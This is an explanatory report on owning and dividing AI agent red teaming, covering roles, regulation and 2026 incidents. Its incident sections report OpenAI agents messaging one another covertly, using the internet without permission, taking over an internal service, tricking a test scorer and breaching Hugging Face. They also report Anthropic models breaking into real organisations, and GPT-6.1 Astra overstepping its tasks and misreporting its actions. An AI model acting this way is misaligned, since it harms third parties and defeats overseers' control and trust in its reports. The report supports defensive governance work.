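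1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 96%

Fourteen failures suggest that the fix has lowered the success rate for that wording. Variants may still work, so the team should also try rewording the attack before closing the finding.

### Automated scans and human testers

Software can rerun saved attacks whenever the agent changes. Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane, for example, schedules scans across an organisation's agents and monitors them for changes in behaviour. Microsoft sells this service, so it has an interest in recommending it, but the case for automation doesn't depend on its product. If a human test takes five working days, repeating it for an agent that changes every week would take one person all 260 working days in a year.

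Even an imperfect scan can help a lot if it runs before release. In the earlier example, one change in 50 opened a dangerous path, which gave a 22 per cent chance of at least one such change per quarter. If a scan caught four out of five of these changes, the chance of at least one reaching users would fall to about 5 per cent.

The dangerous changes a scan misses are likely to be those that show up only when the whole system is tested. Microsoft warns that tests of the model alone won't find contaminated sessions, false claims between agents or attacks that combine many steps. Testers have to run those attacks through the whole system and follow complete tasks. A scan that sends one hostile message and scores the reply could run every hour without finding these problems. AIUC also warns that relying on a few testing methods can give many organisations the same false confidence.

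Human testers are better than automated attackers at noticing that a new tool has created an attack route missing from the threat model, and they were the most effective attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues. An automated attacker can search for new wordings with far less effort, but someone still has to choose its goal from the threat model.

For the triage agent, the team could reasonably run the saved attacks before every release and add an automated adaptive attack whenever the model, main prompt or guardrail changes. People would test the agent every quarter and before any change that adds a source, sink or permission or removes an approval step. A simpler agent that can only choose a label for each issue might need human testing every six months. If the testers can't examine a new tool in time, the team can release the rest of the update and leave that tool switched off.

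## Who in an organisation should own red teaming and threat modelling?

A plan to test the triage agent every quarter will lapse unless somebody is responsible for it. But if one person has the whole job, it will usually be whoever knows the agent best, and that is often also the person who most wants it released. An organisation can avoid both problems by splitting ownership into five roles and deciding which roles one person may hold at the same time.

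### The five roles

A manager who says that the security team "owns" red teaming could mean any of the roles in this table.

| Role | What it involves | Example for the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for the risk | Explaining to the organisation's leaders why the agent was running and what went wrong | The head of developer support explains how private code got into a comment |
| Doing the work | Writing the threat model, and designing and running the attacks | A tester files hostile issues in the test copy |
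| Fixing | Changing the agent, its permissions or its guardrails | An engineer removes access to the private repository |
| Accepting residual risk | Deciding that the agent may run with a known weakness | An executive lets the agent post links to approved sites, although one of those sites could be compromised |
| Checking | Confirming from the records that the other four roles were carried out | An auditor picks one finding and asks to see the retest |

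Confusion about these roles can leave a flaw open even when everyone has done their job. Suppose a tester reports a leak, and an engineer changes a filter and closes the ticket. Neither was responsible for retesting the agent, so nobody notices that a reworded attack still works.

The person accountable for a risk remains accountable for as long as the agent runs. Accepting a residual risk is a single decision about a particular attack path, and it may need someone more senior. For example, the head of developer support can reasonably accept that a flood of issues might run up the model bill. But a leak of customers' code would hurt the whole company, so someone more senior should decide whether to accept that risk.

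Some invented figures show why. Suppose that delaying a release of the triage agent by a month would cost the support department $40,000 in extra work. Releasing it now carries a 2 per cent chance of a leak during that month, and a leak would cost the company $5 million. The expected loss is:

0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

The company should therefore wait. But if only a quarter of the loss would come out of the support department's budget, the department's expected loss is $25,000. Its head could then expect releasing the agent to leave the department $15,000 better off, at the company's expense.

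A security team, by contrast, tends to be too cautious, because it gets blamed for a leak but doesn't benefit from faster support. It might block the release even if the chance of a leak were only 0.2 per cent and the expected loss $10,000. The best person to decide whether to accept a serious risk is someone responsible for both the support work and the damage from a leak.

Other combinations of roles do less harm. An engineer can fix a flaw and rerun the saved attack to test the fix, but someone else should decide whether to close the finding, because the engineer will tend to try the wordings that the fix was designed to stop. Whoever checks the work should hold none of the other roles, or they will be reviewing their own decisions.

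### What the guidance assigns and leaves open

Six government agencies in five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, produced the most authoritative guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released it with its partners on 1 May and listed "accountability gaps" among the risks that agents bring. The guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors and harm the system causes. It also tells them to model threats before deployment and to run regular red-team exercises that test how agents behave.

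The agencies do not say which job or department should own red teaming and threat modelling. They label each part of the guidance as most relevant to developers, vendors or operators, but that only helps to divide work between organisations. A company that buys an agent still has to decide whether its security chief or its head of support should arrange the tests.

A company should make that choice before anything goes wrong, as one of the guidance's scenarios shows. Several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. Each agent handled only part of the task and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused the error. If the company has already named an owner for the whole process, that person can stop the payments and deal with the people affected while engineers look for the cause.

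The guidance comes closest to naming who accepts risk in its appendix of prerequisites, where the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say a system should include only components "that the owner fully understands and accepts the risks of". This is a demanding standard for a business manager. The head of developer support knows what a good comment looks like, but may not know that a supplier's tool description can carry an attack. Someone with that knowledge has to explain the risk before the manager can meaningfully accept it.

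The agencies also want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. This favours the security function over a separate AI team, at least for setting the rules and tracking findings.

OWASP's *General controls*, part of its advice on AI security, gives an organisation's security programme responsibility for AI-specific threats and the resulting risks. The document includes threat modelling and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) among ordinary secure development practices, and says AI does not need an isolated framework. But it says technical teams usually depend on AI engineers for AI-specific controls, because most of these need deep expertise. Security staff may therefore run the programme but need AI engineers for some of the work.

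OWASP suggests assigning responsibility for the model, for the data and for governing risk. For the triage agent, these responsibilities could fall to three people. The engineer who chooses the model may never have met the person in charge of the private repository, whose code a leak would expose. If the system had a single owner, the person in charge of the repository could easily have no say in whether the agent may read it.

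ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, deals mainly with governance. According to OWASP, it extends an organisation's risk management but doesn't cover engineering details, such as how to validate a model continuously or track its versions. A company that adopts the standard will still need its own rules for who red-teams an agent after a model update and who can hold back the update. OWASP also refers readers to the US standards institute NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for help analysing risk.

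### The system owner

The system owner is the natural choice to answer for the risk, because they decide what the agent is for and can usually take away a permission or switch the agent off. They also see the problems a bad guardrail causes, because their own staff have to handle the issues it blocks.

An owner also provides continuity. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm. A tester who examined the agent before launch would have moved on long before, but an owner is still there when the agent's job grows and can be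 required to reapply for its permissions.

The owner is a poor choice for setting the scope of the tests. Someone whose bonus depends on a launch date can leave out the most worrying attack without lying, for example by calling it unrealistic. Even a scrupulous owner may share the engineers' assumptions about what the agent will do. Owners also rarely have the skill to adapt attacks to get past a guardrail.

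The people who built the agent need to draft the threat model, because they know which files enter the prompt and why the access token covers a second repository. Someone outside the team should be able to challenge the draft, since they can add attack paths that the builders had ruled out.

### The security function

A security department already tracks vulnerabilities, handles incidents and arranges penetration tests. If it also runs red teaming and threat modelling for agents, it records a leak through the triage agent in the same system as a leak through a web server, with the same deadlines for fixing it. The department normally gains nothing from an early launch, so it is a credible judge of what to test.

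The department's staff may know little about language models, though, and they know less than the agent's own team about what the agent does. They could also treat the job too narrowly. If they tested only for attacks, they would miss the accidental leak listed in the triage agent's threat table.

Making the security department accountable for the risk can also make everyone else feel less responsible. If engineers believe that security's approval makes the agent safe, they have less reason to report odd behaviour. The security department should therefore own the testing process, while the system owner remains accountable for the agent.

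### A central AI red team

Attacking agents well takes practice, and a specialist team gets more of it than a tester who examines one agent a year. The team can also reuse what it learns. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition which showed that one attack template can work on many models, so an attack found on one of a company's agents is worth trying on the rest.

The main practical objection is capacity. If a human test takes five working days and every agent needs one each quarter, each agent uses 20 days a year. One tester, working all 260 working days, could cover 13 agents. A company with 60 agents would need:

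60 × 20 ÷ 260 ≈ 4.6 testers

That leaves no time for retests, holidays or unplanned changes. When the queue gets too long, product teams will wait or find reasons why their change does not need a test. The company can reserve the specialists for its riskiest agents and let product teams run saved attacks on the rest. Singapore's ARC framework has a similar division of work, in which developers fill in the forms and a central team checks them.

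Software can do some of the attacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape its sealed training environment or reach agents they are meant to be isolated from. This lets an organisation test more, but a person still has to choose the targets and decide what a finding means.

A central team also doesn't work closely with the agents it tests, so it may be excellent at prompt injection but not know that the company's private repository contains a customer's code. The agent's engineers should therefore explain the system to the testers at the start, without choosing their attacks.

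### The risk function and internal audit

A risk department can set the scales for impact and likelihood, and the level above which a manager may not accept a risk alone. This stops each product team from defining "low risk" for itself. The department can also add up the risks of many agents, each of which might look tolerable to its owner.

Internal auditors have the most independence, since they usually report to the board or one of its committees. They are well placed to check whether the company followed its own rules, but few could design an adaptive attack, and they would lose some of their independence by trying. For example, an auditor who helped choose the triage agent's guardrail would later have to judge that choice.

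Auditors can still find serious failures without attacking anything. They can ask who accepted a particular risk and whether that person had the authority. They can compare the version that the red team tested with the version now running. If a finding was closed on Monday and the fix went live on Wednesday, nobody could have retested the live version before closing the finding.

However, an auditor who looks only for signatures will miss poor tests. A report of 20 failed attacks can be complete and signed but provide little evidence that the agent is secure. The auditor should have a technical reviewer from another team or outside the organisation check a sample of the reports.

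### OpenAI's safety team and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026 illustrates the tension between knowing a system and being independent of it. The company placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

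Chen's argument has some force, because a safety team that first sees a model just before launch can do little except approve or delay it. But a department that answers to an executive who is also responsible for research is less independent of the people whose work it judges. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

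Glaese used the authority to stop work after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The company set stricter safety requirements for its training runs, and Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Glaese warned staff they could not continue their workloads until the runs met those requirements, however long that took. An executive in charge of both research and safety can give such an order without negotiating with another department.

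Internal tests led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The original report did not identify the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

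The failures would matter in any agent with tools. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. A triage agent that behaved like this might open a repository nobody had asked it to read and omit this from its log summary.

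Jain explained the reasons for the decision, but neither Rai nor the Free Press Journal reports whether Jain, Glaese, the chief executive or a committee had final authority over it. OpenAI said in November that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is unclear whether either body considered GPT-6.1. OpenAI has also changed its process since July, so the November account may not match the procedure it followed in September.

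OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 had a commercial cost. It came just before the company's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be making this decision. Companies have strong financial reasons to release their best model, and a competitor might ignore similar findings. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

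The case shows that internal findings can stop a valuable release, even at a company whose safety department sits close to research. It doesn't show how often this happens, because outsiders seldom hear about findings that failed to stop a release. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The attorney general describes the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Both claims are still allegations.

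OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after it scrapped the model's predecessor, GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two weaknesses that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. The two decisions could be consistent, since the tests may have differed and the new model's weakness may have been much milder. But somebody at OpenAI accepted the residual risk, and outsiders cannot compare the decisions without knowing what standard a model had to meet for release.

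Other organisations can avoid this uncertainty by writing down the conditions for release before testing starts. For the triage agent, one condition could be that the fake secret never leaves the test copy during the agreed attacks. If the secret leaks and an executive releases the agent anyway, the record will show that the executive overruled the condition.

OpenAI has since brought in four outside organisations to check its work, and the terms for one of them would also suit an internal red team. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally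 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

A company could apply the same rule to the triage agent's testers. The system owner could correct a factual error in the report and add a written disagreement, but could not delete a finding.

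### Illustration: a large firm that builds the triage agent

Suppose a software company with 2,000 employees builds the triage agent and runs 59 other agents. Its security department has a six-person AI red team, and its internal audit team reports to the board. The head of developer support is the system owner. The allocation below is one reasonable arrangement.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
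| Write the threat model | The agent's lead engineer, with a security engineer who can add attack paths | The lead engineer knows how the agent works |
| Set the test scope | The AI red team | The owner may add attacks but may not remove any |
| Attack the agent | The AI red team, while the agent's engineers run saved attacks before each release | Specialists spend their time on new attacks |
| Fix flaws | The agent's engineers | They can judge what else a change will affect |
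| Retest | The tester who found the flaw | The tester knows how the attack worked and how to vary it |
| Accept residual risk | The system owner if the impact is 3 or lower, and the chief operating officer if it is 4 or 5 | The chief operating officer answers for support and security alike |
| Stop a release | The system owner, the head of the red team or the head of security | Any one of them can act without the others' consent |
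| Check the process | Internal audit | It has no part in building or testing the agent |

Only the chief operating officer can overrule a stop, and must do so in writing. The officer has five working days to decide, which limits the delay if the red team has been too cautious. The person responsible for the private repository must also agree before anyone accepts a risk to its code.

Suppose the engineers add a tool that opens links, so that the agent can read error logs on other sites. The red team tests the agent on 200 hostile issues, and in three of them it leaks the fake secret through a web address. The head of the red team blocks the new tool, so the update goes out with it switched off.

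The engineers then restrict the tool to an approved list of sites, and the tester reruns the three successful attacks five times each. If each attack used to work about half the time, five runs would have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one success at that rate. All 15 runs fail, but while trying new wordings the tester notices that one approved site shows its users which addresses visitors have requested. An attacker with an account there could still collect the secret. The system owner wants to keep the site because many customers post their logs on it. Since the impact of a leak is rated 5, the decision goes to the chief operating officer.

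The officer needs a short record that covers the attack path, the test results, the benefit of keeping the site and the alternatives. One alternative is to ask customers to paste the relevant lines into the issue. This takes them about a minute and removes the attack path, so the officer refuses to accept the risk and the engineers take the site off the list. If the officer had accepted it, the record would also need an expiry date and a list of changes that would end the acceptance early, such as access to another repository.

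Six months later, an auditor picks this finding to check. The auditor confirms that the site is still off the live agent's list and that the tester closed the finding after the engineers made the change.

A leak in the live agent needs a faster response than any of these steps allow. The engineer on call should be able to switch the agent off without asking anyone, since an unnecessary stop only slows replies for a few hours. Switching it back on should require the agreement of the system owner and the head of security, because a hasty restart could repeat the leak.

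### Illustration: a small firm that buys one

A firm with 25 employees buys a similar agent from a vendor. The firm has no security department. Its lead engineer, who will be the system owner, wants the agent because it would save her several hours a week. The firm can't keep every role separate, so it gives other people the roles in which her wish to use the agent could most affect her decisions.

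| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the threat model | The lead engineer, in two pages, using the vendor's documentation and the permissions on the access token |
| Set the test scope | An outside tester, after talking to the lead engineer |
| Attack the agent | The outside tester before launch, and a second engineer with saved attacks after later changes |
| Fix flaws | The lead engineer for settings and permissions, and the vendor for everything else |
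| Retest | The second engineer, or the outside tester if private code could leak |
| Accept residual risk | The managing director |
| Stop a release | The lead engineer, the second engineer or the managing director |
| Check the process | The managing director, with help from the outside tester once a year |

The managing director both accepts risks and checks the process, which is a weakness. The outside tester's annual visit reduces this weakness, because someone else then reviews the risks the director accepted. The company's contract with the vendor determines what the vendor must fix and how quickly.

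The director probably won't know whether a 2 per cent attack success rate is good, so the tester's report should describe the worst outcome in plain words, such as "a stranger could read a customer's source code by opening an issue". The director can judge that without understanding how the model works.

Anyone authorised to stop the agent needs a way to do it that doesn't depend on the vendor. The simplest way is to revoke the agent's access token. The firm should try this once before launch, because the vendor's service might hold a second token that still works.

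The firm can avoid much of this work by never giving the agent access to its private repository. If no private code reaches the agent by another route, the worst leaks in the threat table can't happen, and the remaining tests mostly cover bad links, saved notes and the model bill. The second engineer could run a small set of these tests in an afternoon. Four five-day outside tests a year would take 20 days of a specialist's time, which is a large expense for an agent that saves a few hours a week.

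If the lead engineer later asks for access to private code because the agent's answers are too vague, the managing director can treat the request as a new decision. By then the firm will know how many hours the agent has saved, and can compare the benefit of better answers with the cost of the tests that this access would require.

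## How is responsibility divided between developers, vendors, deployers and outside testers?

The firm with 25 employees controls only part of the triage agent it bought. One company trained the model, another built the agent around it, and the firm decided which repositories the agent may read. Each can test its own part, but whether private code leaks depends on all three. The main legal duties to test or audit fall on the companies that train the most powerful models, so contracts have to assign most of the other responsibilities.

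### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it controls in the triage agent | What its own test can show | What that test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its training | How often the model follows hostile text in the developer's scenarios | The firm's repositories, access token and added tools |
| Vendor | The main prompt, standard tools, memory and built-in guardrails | Whether a standard installation leaks a fake secret | Settings that a customer changes |
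| Deployer | The access token, the connected data and the approval settings | Whether this installation leaks | Later changes by the vendor or developer |
| Outside tester | Usually nothing | What the agreed attacks achieve with the agreed access | Everything outside the agreed scope |

One company can hold several of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two products. OpenAI controls both the model and the design of its ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. HubSpot, a business software company, sells Breeze, which customers use to set up their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will do with Breeze, and the customers can't inspect the model.

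Suppose the triage agent's developer attacks its model 1,000 times with hostile text, and the model obeys twice. The vendor then tests a standard installation, in which a person approves every comment, and finds no leak in 300 attempts. The firm buys the agent and switches off approval because it delays replies. It also gives the agent a token that covers all the firm's private repositories and adds another supplier's tool for opening links.

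The developer and the vendor may both have tested competently, but the vendor never tested the agent without approval, and neither company tested it with the link tool. An issue filed by a stranger could now make the agent send out private code in a web address, which was impossible in the vendor's test.

The firm's own test could find this path, but the result would hold only until somebody else changed the agent. If the vendor moves to a new model a month later, the firm may not notice. HubSpot's software, for example, selects the model for Breeze automatically. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined instead let customers choose among several developers' models. A vendor's test on one model reveals little about the others.

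An outside tester's findings depend on the access it gets. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the terms on which outsiders tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, though at least one could use a version without safety filters. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute looked mainly at cyber, biological and chemical dangers and at the safeguards against them. A buyer therefore learns very little from these two government institutes' involvement about whether a bug report could make an agent publish source code.

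### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could affect public health, safety, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. These providers must evaluate their models using up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

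These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

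The AI Office may not be able to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the work. Lawfare also explains that the powers cover providers of general-purpose models, not deployers of high-risk AI systems.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and are using it to meet their duties. The code's commitment on allocating responsibility concerns roles inside the developer's own organisation, such as who manages a risk and who oversees that work. It does not divide testing between the developer, the vendor and the deployer.

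The Act's rules on high-risk systems will apply to more companies, but they have been postponed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even then, an agent that sorts bug reports probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Vendors and deployers of certain systems have had to follow new transparency rules since August, but those rules don't require anyone to test an agent by attacking it.

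In July 2026, the US state of Illinois passed SB 315, which requires large developers of frontier models to pay for an independent audit every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only state law of its kind. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

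The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that this happens on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

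These are sensible conditions for any outside review, but the auditor's job is to check whether the developer complies with the bill's requirements, including its own published safety framework. The bill doesn't say that the auditor must attack the model. The framework deals with catastrophes, which the bill defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. If a triage agent leaked one firm's source code, the harm would be far below that threshold.

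Article 55 and the Illinois audit therefore bind only developers. Neither normally covers a vendor that builds on another company's model or the firm that uses the agent. Data protection law and ordinary liability rules may still apply after a leak, but they don't specify who should have run which test.

The firm's contract with the vendor has to fill that gap. It should state which tests the vendor runs and on which model, and how much notice the vendor gives before changing the model or a tool. It should also say whether the firm may run its own attacks on the agent, how quickly the vendor must fix a serious flaw, and how soon it must report an incident.

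### What vendors disclose about their tests

A buyer would need fewer promises in the contract if vendors published their test results, but most don't. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents that were publicly available on 31 December 2025. They chose these from 95 candidates, favouring agents that were highly autonomous and either widely used or made by a major company. They recorded 45 details about each agent from public documents, then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. The companies gave substantive comments on only four agents.

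| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| Outside testing documented | 3 |
| A system card about the agent itself | 4 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a programme for reporting flaws | 18 |

The three agents with documented outside testing are Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The four with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All of these agents come from companies that train their own models.

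Vendors disclose the least about the safety of agents sold to businesses. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66 per cent of the safety items on agents for business workflows, compared with 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat agents. Vendors of business products tend to publish data security certificates instead. HubSpot discloses that PacketLabs penetration-tested Breeze, but not the method or results.

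In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, one of the researchers says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. A buyer could easily make the same mistake by accepting the model's system card as evidence about the agent. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four of which have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

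The counts measure only what companies publish, so they may miss good tests whose results vendors share only with customers. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as a product that only triages bug reports, and some vendors may have published more since December. Still, a buyer should assume that the results it needs are not public, and ask for them before signing. Useful results include the version, the model, the tools that were switched on, the number of attacks and who carried them out.

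### Tests that harmed outsiders in 2026

Contracts also have to cover the damage that testing itself can do. Two AI developers disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. In both cases, the models ran without the public versions' safeguards because the developers wanted to measure what the models could do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
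|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the testing firm Irregular |
| Who was responsible for the set-up | OpenAI | Irregular for the test environment, Anthropic for the instructions to the model |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face, and accounts at other services | Three organisations |
| When the intrusions happened | 11 to 13 July for Hugging Face | From April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
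| When those affected were told | 20 July for Hugging Face | 27 July, though one could not be reached |

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and made some repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

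OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although another team had seen such messages in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This all happened within one company, so staff needed no contract to share warnings.

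Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It also reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents had probably played a role, and it told the public a day later.

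OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company is also writing down who may stop an evaluation, who tells affected organisations and who approves a restart.

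*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outsiders found in a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board, and that agents had tried to trick the software that scored the test. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

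The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the findings, says that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the warnings in May, so the investigation is better evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI's staff let them continue. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* criticised OpenAI's terms as too restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

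Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at real organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one that belonged to a security company.

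Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew until the review. Anthropic says both companies could have checked the connections beforehand or read the records more carefully. It has chosen to plan its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The fixes include more monitoring of test runs and stricter checks on outside testing firms.

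The review started on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It identified the three cases on 24 July and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The earliest intrusions happened in April, so at least one organisation was exposed for 88 days or more before Anthropic tried to warn it. Anthropic had identified the case only three days before that attempt. A contract requiring a warning within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward by about two days, whereas someone reading the records during the test could have brought it forward by nearly three months.

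METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would help outsiders learn from failures, but the organisations running a test still need to agree beforehand how to prevent them.

### What a testing agreement must settle

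Suppose the small firm hires an outside tester to attack its triage agent. The agent runs on the vendor's servers and posts on GitHub, so the firm can't authorise the whole test alone. The vendor has to agree in writing, and the test has to stay within GitHub's rules. The table gives possible terms for the agreement.

| Subject | Possible term for the triage agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | The tester may attack two named test repositories and one test account, and nothing else |
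| Isolation | The vendor builds the test copy, and the tester confirms before the first attack that it can't reach anything outside the scope |
| Monitoring | A named person at the vendor watches the tool log while attacks run, and the tester receives a copy |
| Authority to stop | The firm, the vendor or the tester can stop the test alone, but all three must agree to restart it |
| Notification | Whoever suspects harm to an outsider tells the other two within an hour, and the firm warns the outsider within 24 hours |
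| Liability | The agreement states who pays for which kind of damage, up to what amount, and who carries insurance |

The scope of a test has to be given to the attacking software as well as to the people who sign the contract. Anthropic's instructions did not limit where its models could look, and one fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept its models off the internet. But a list isn't enough by itself, because in the most serious case the model identified its target as a real system and continued the attack.

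Somebody therefore has to check the isolation as well as promise it. If the contract contains only the promise that "the parties will use an isolated environment", the vendor and the tester can each assume that the other has confirmed it, much as Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other. Naming one party to build the test copy and another to check it makes clear who is responsible for each. The check takes a few minutes and should be repeated whenever the set-up changes.

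People with the authority to stop an evaluation should be able to do so without proof that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff had an explanation for the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue. Under the company's new rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause.

Early notification can also help the people investigating. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files their agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face recognised two passwords that it had already replaced after the attack, and had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. These details helped both companies realise they were looking at the same incident. If OpenAI had waited until it was certain, they might have taken longer to make the connection.

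The reporting duties in Illinois are no substitute for a notification clause. The engrossed bill gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the report goes to the state, not to the organisation that the model attacked. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether they had.

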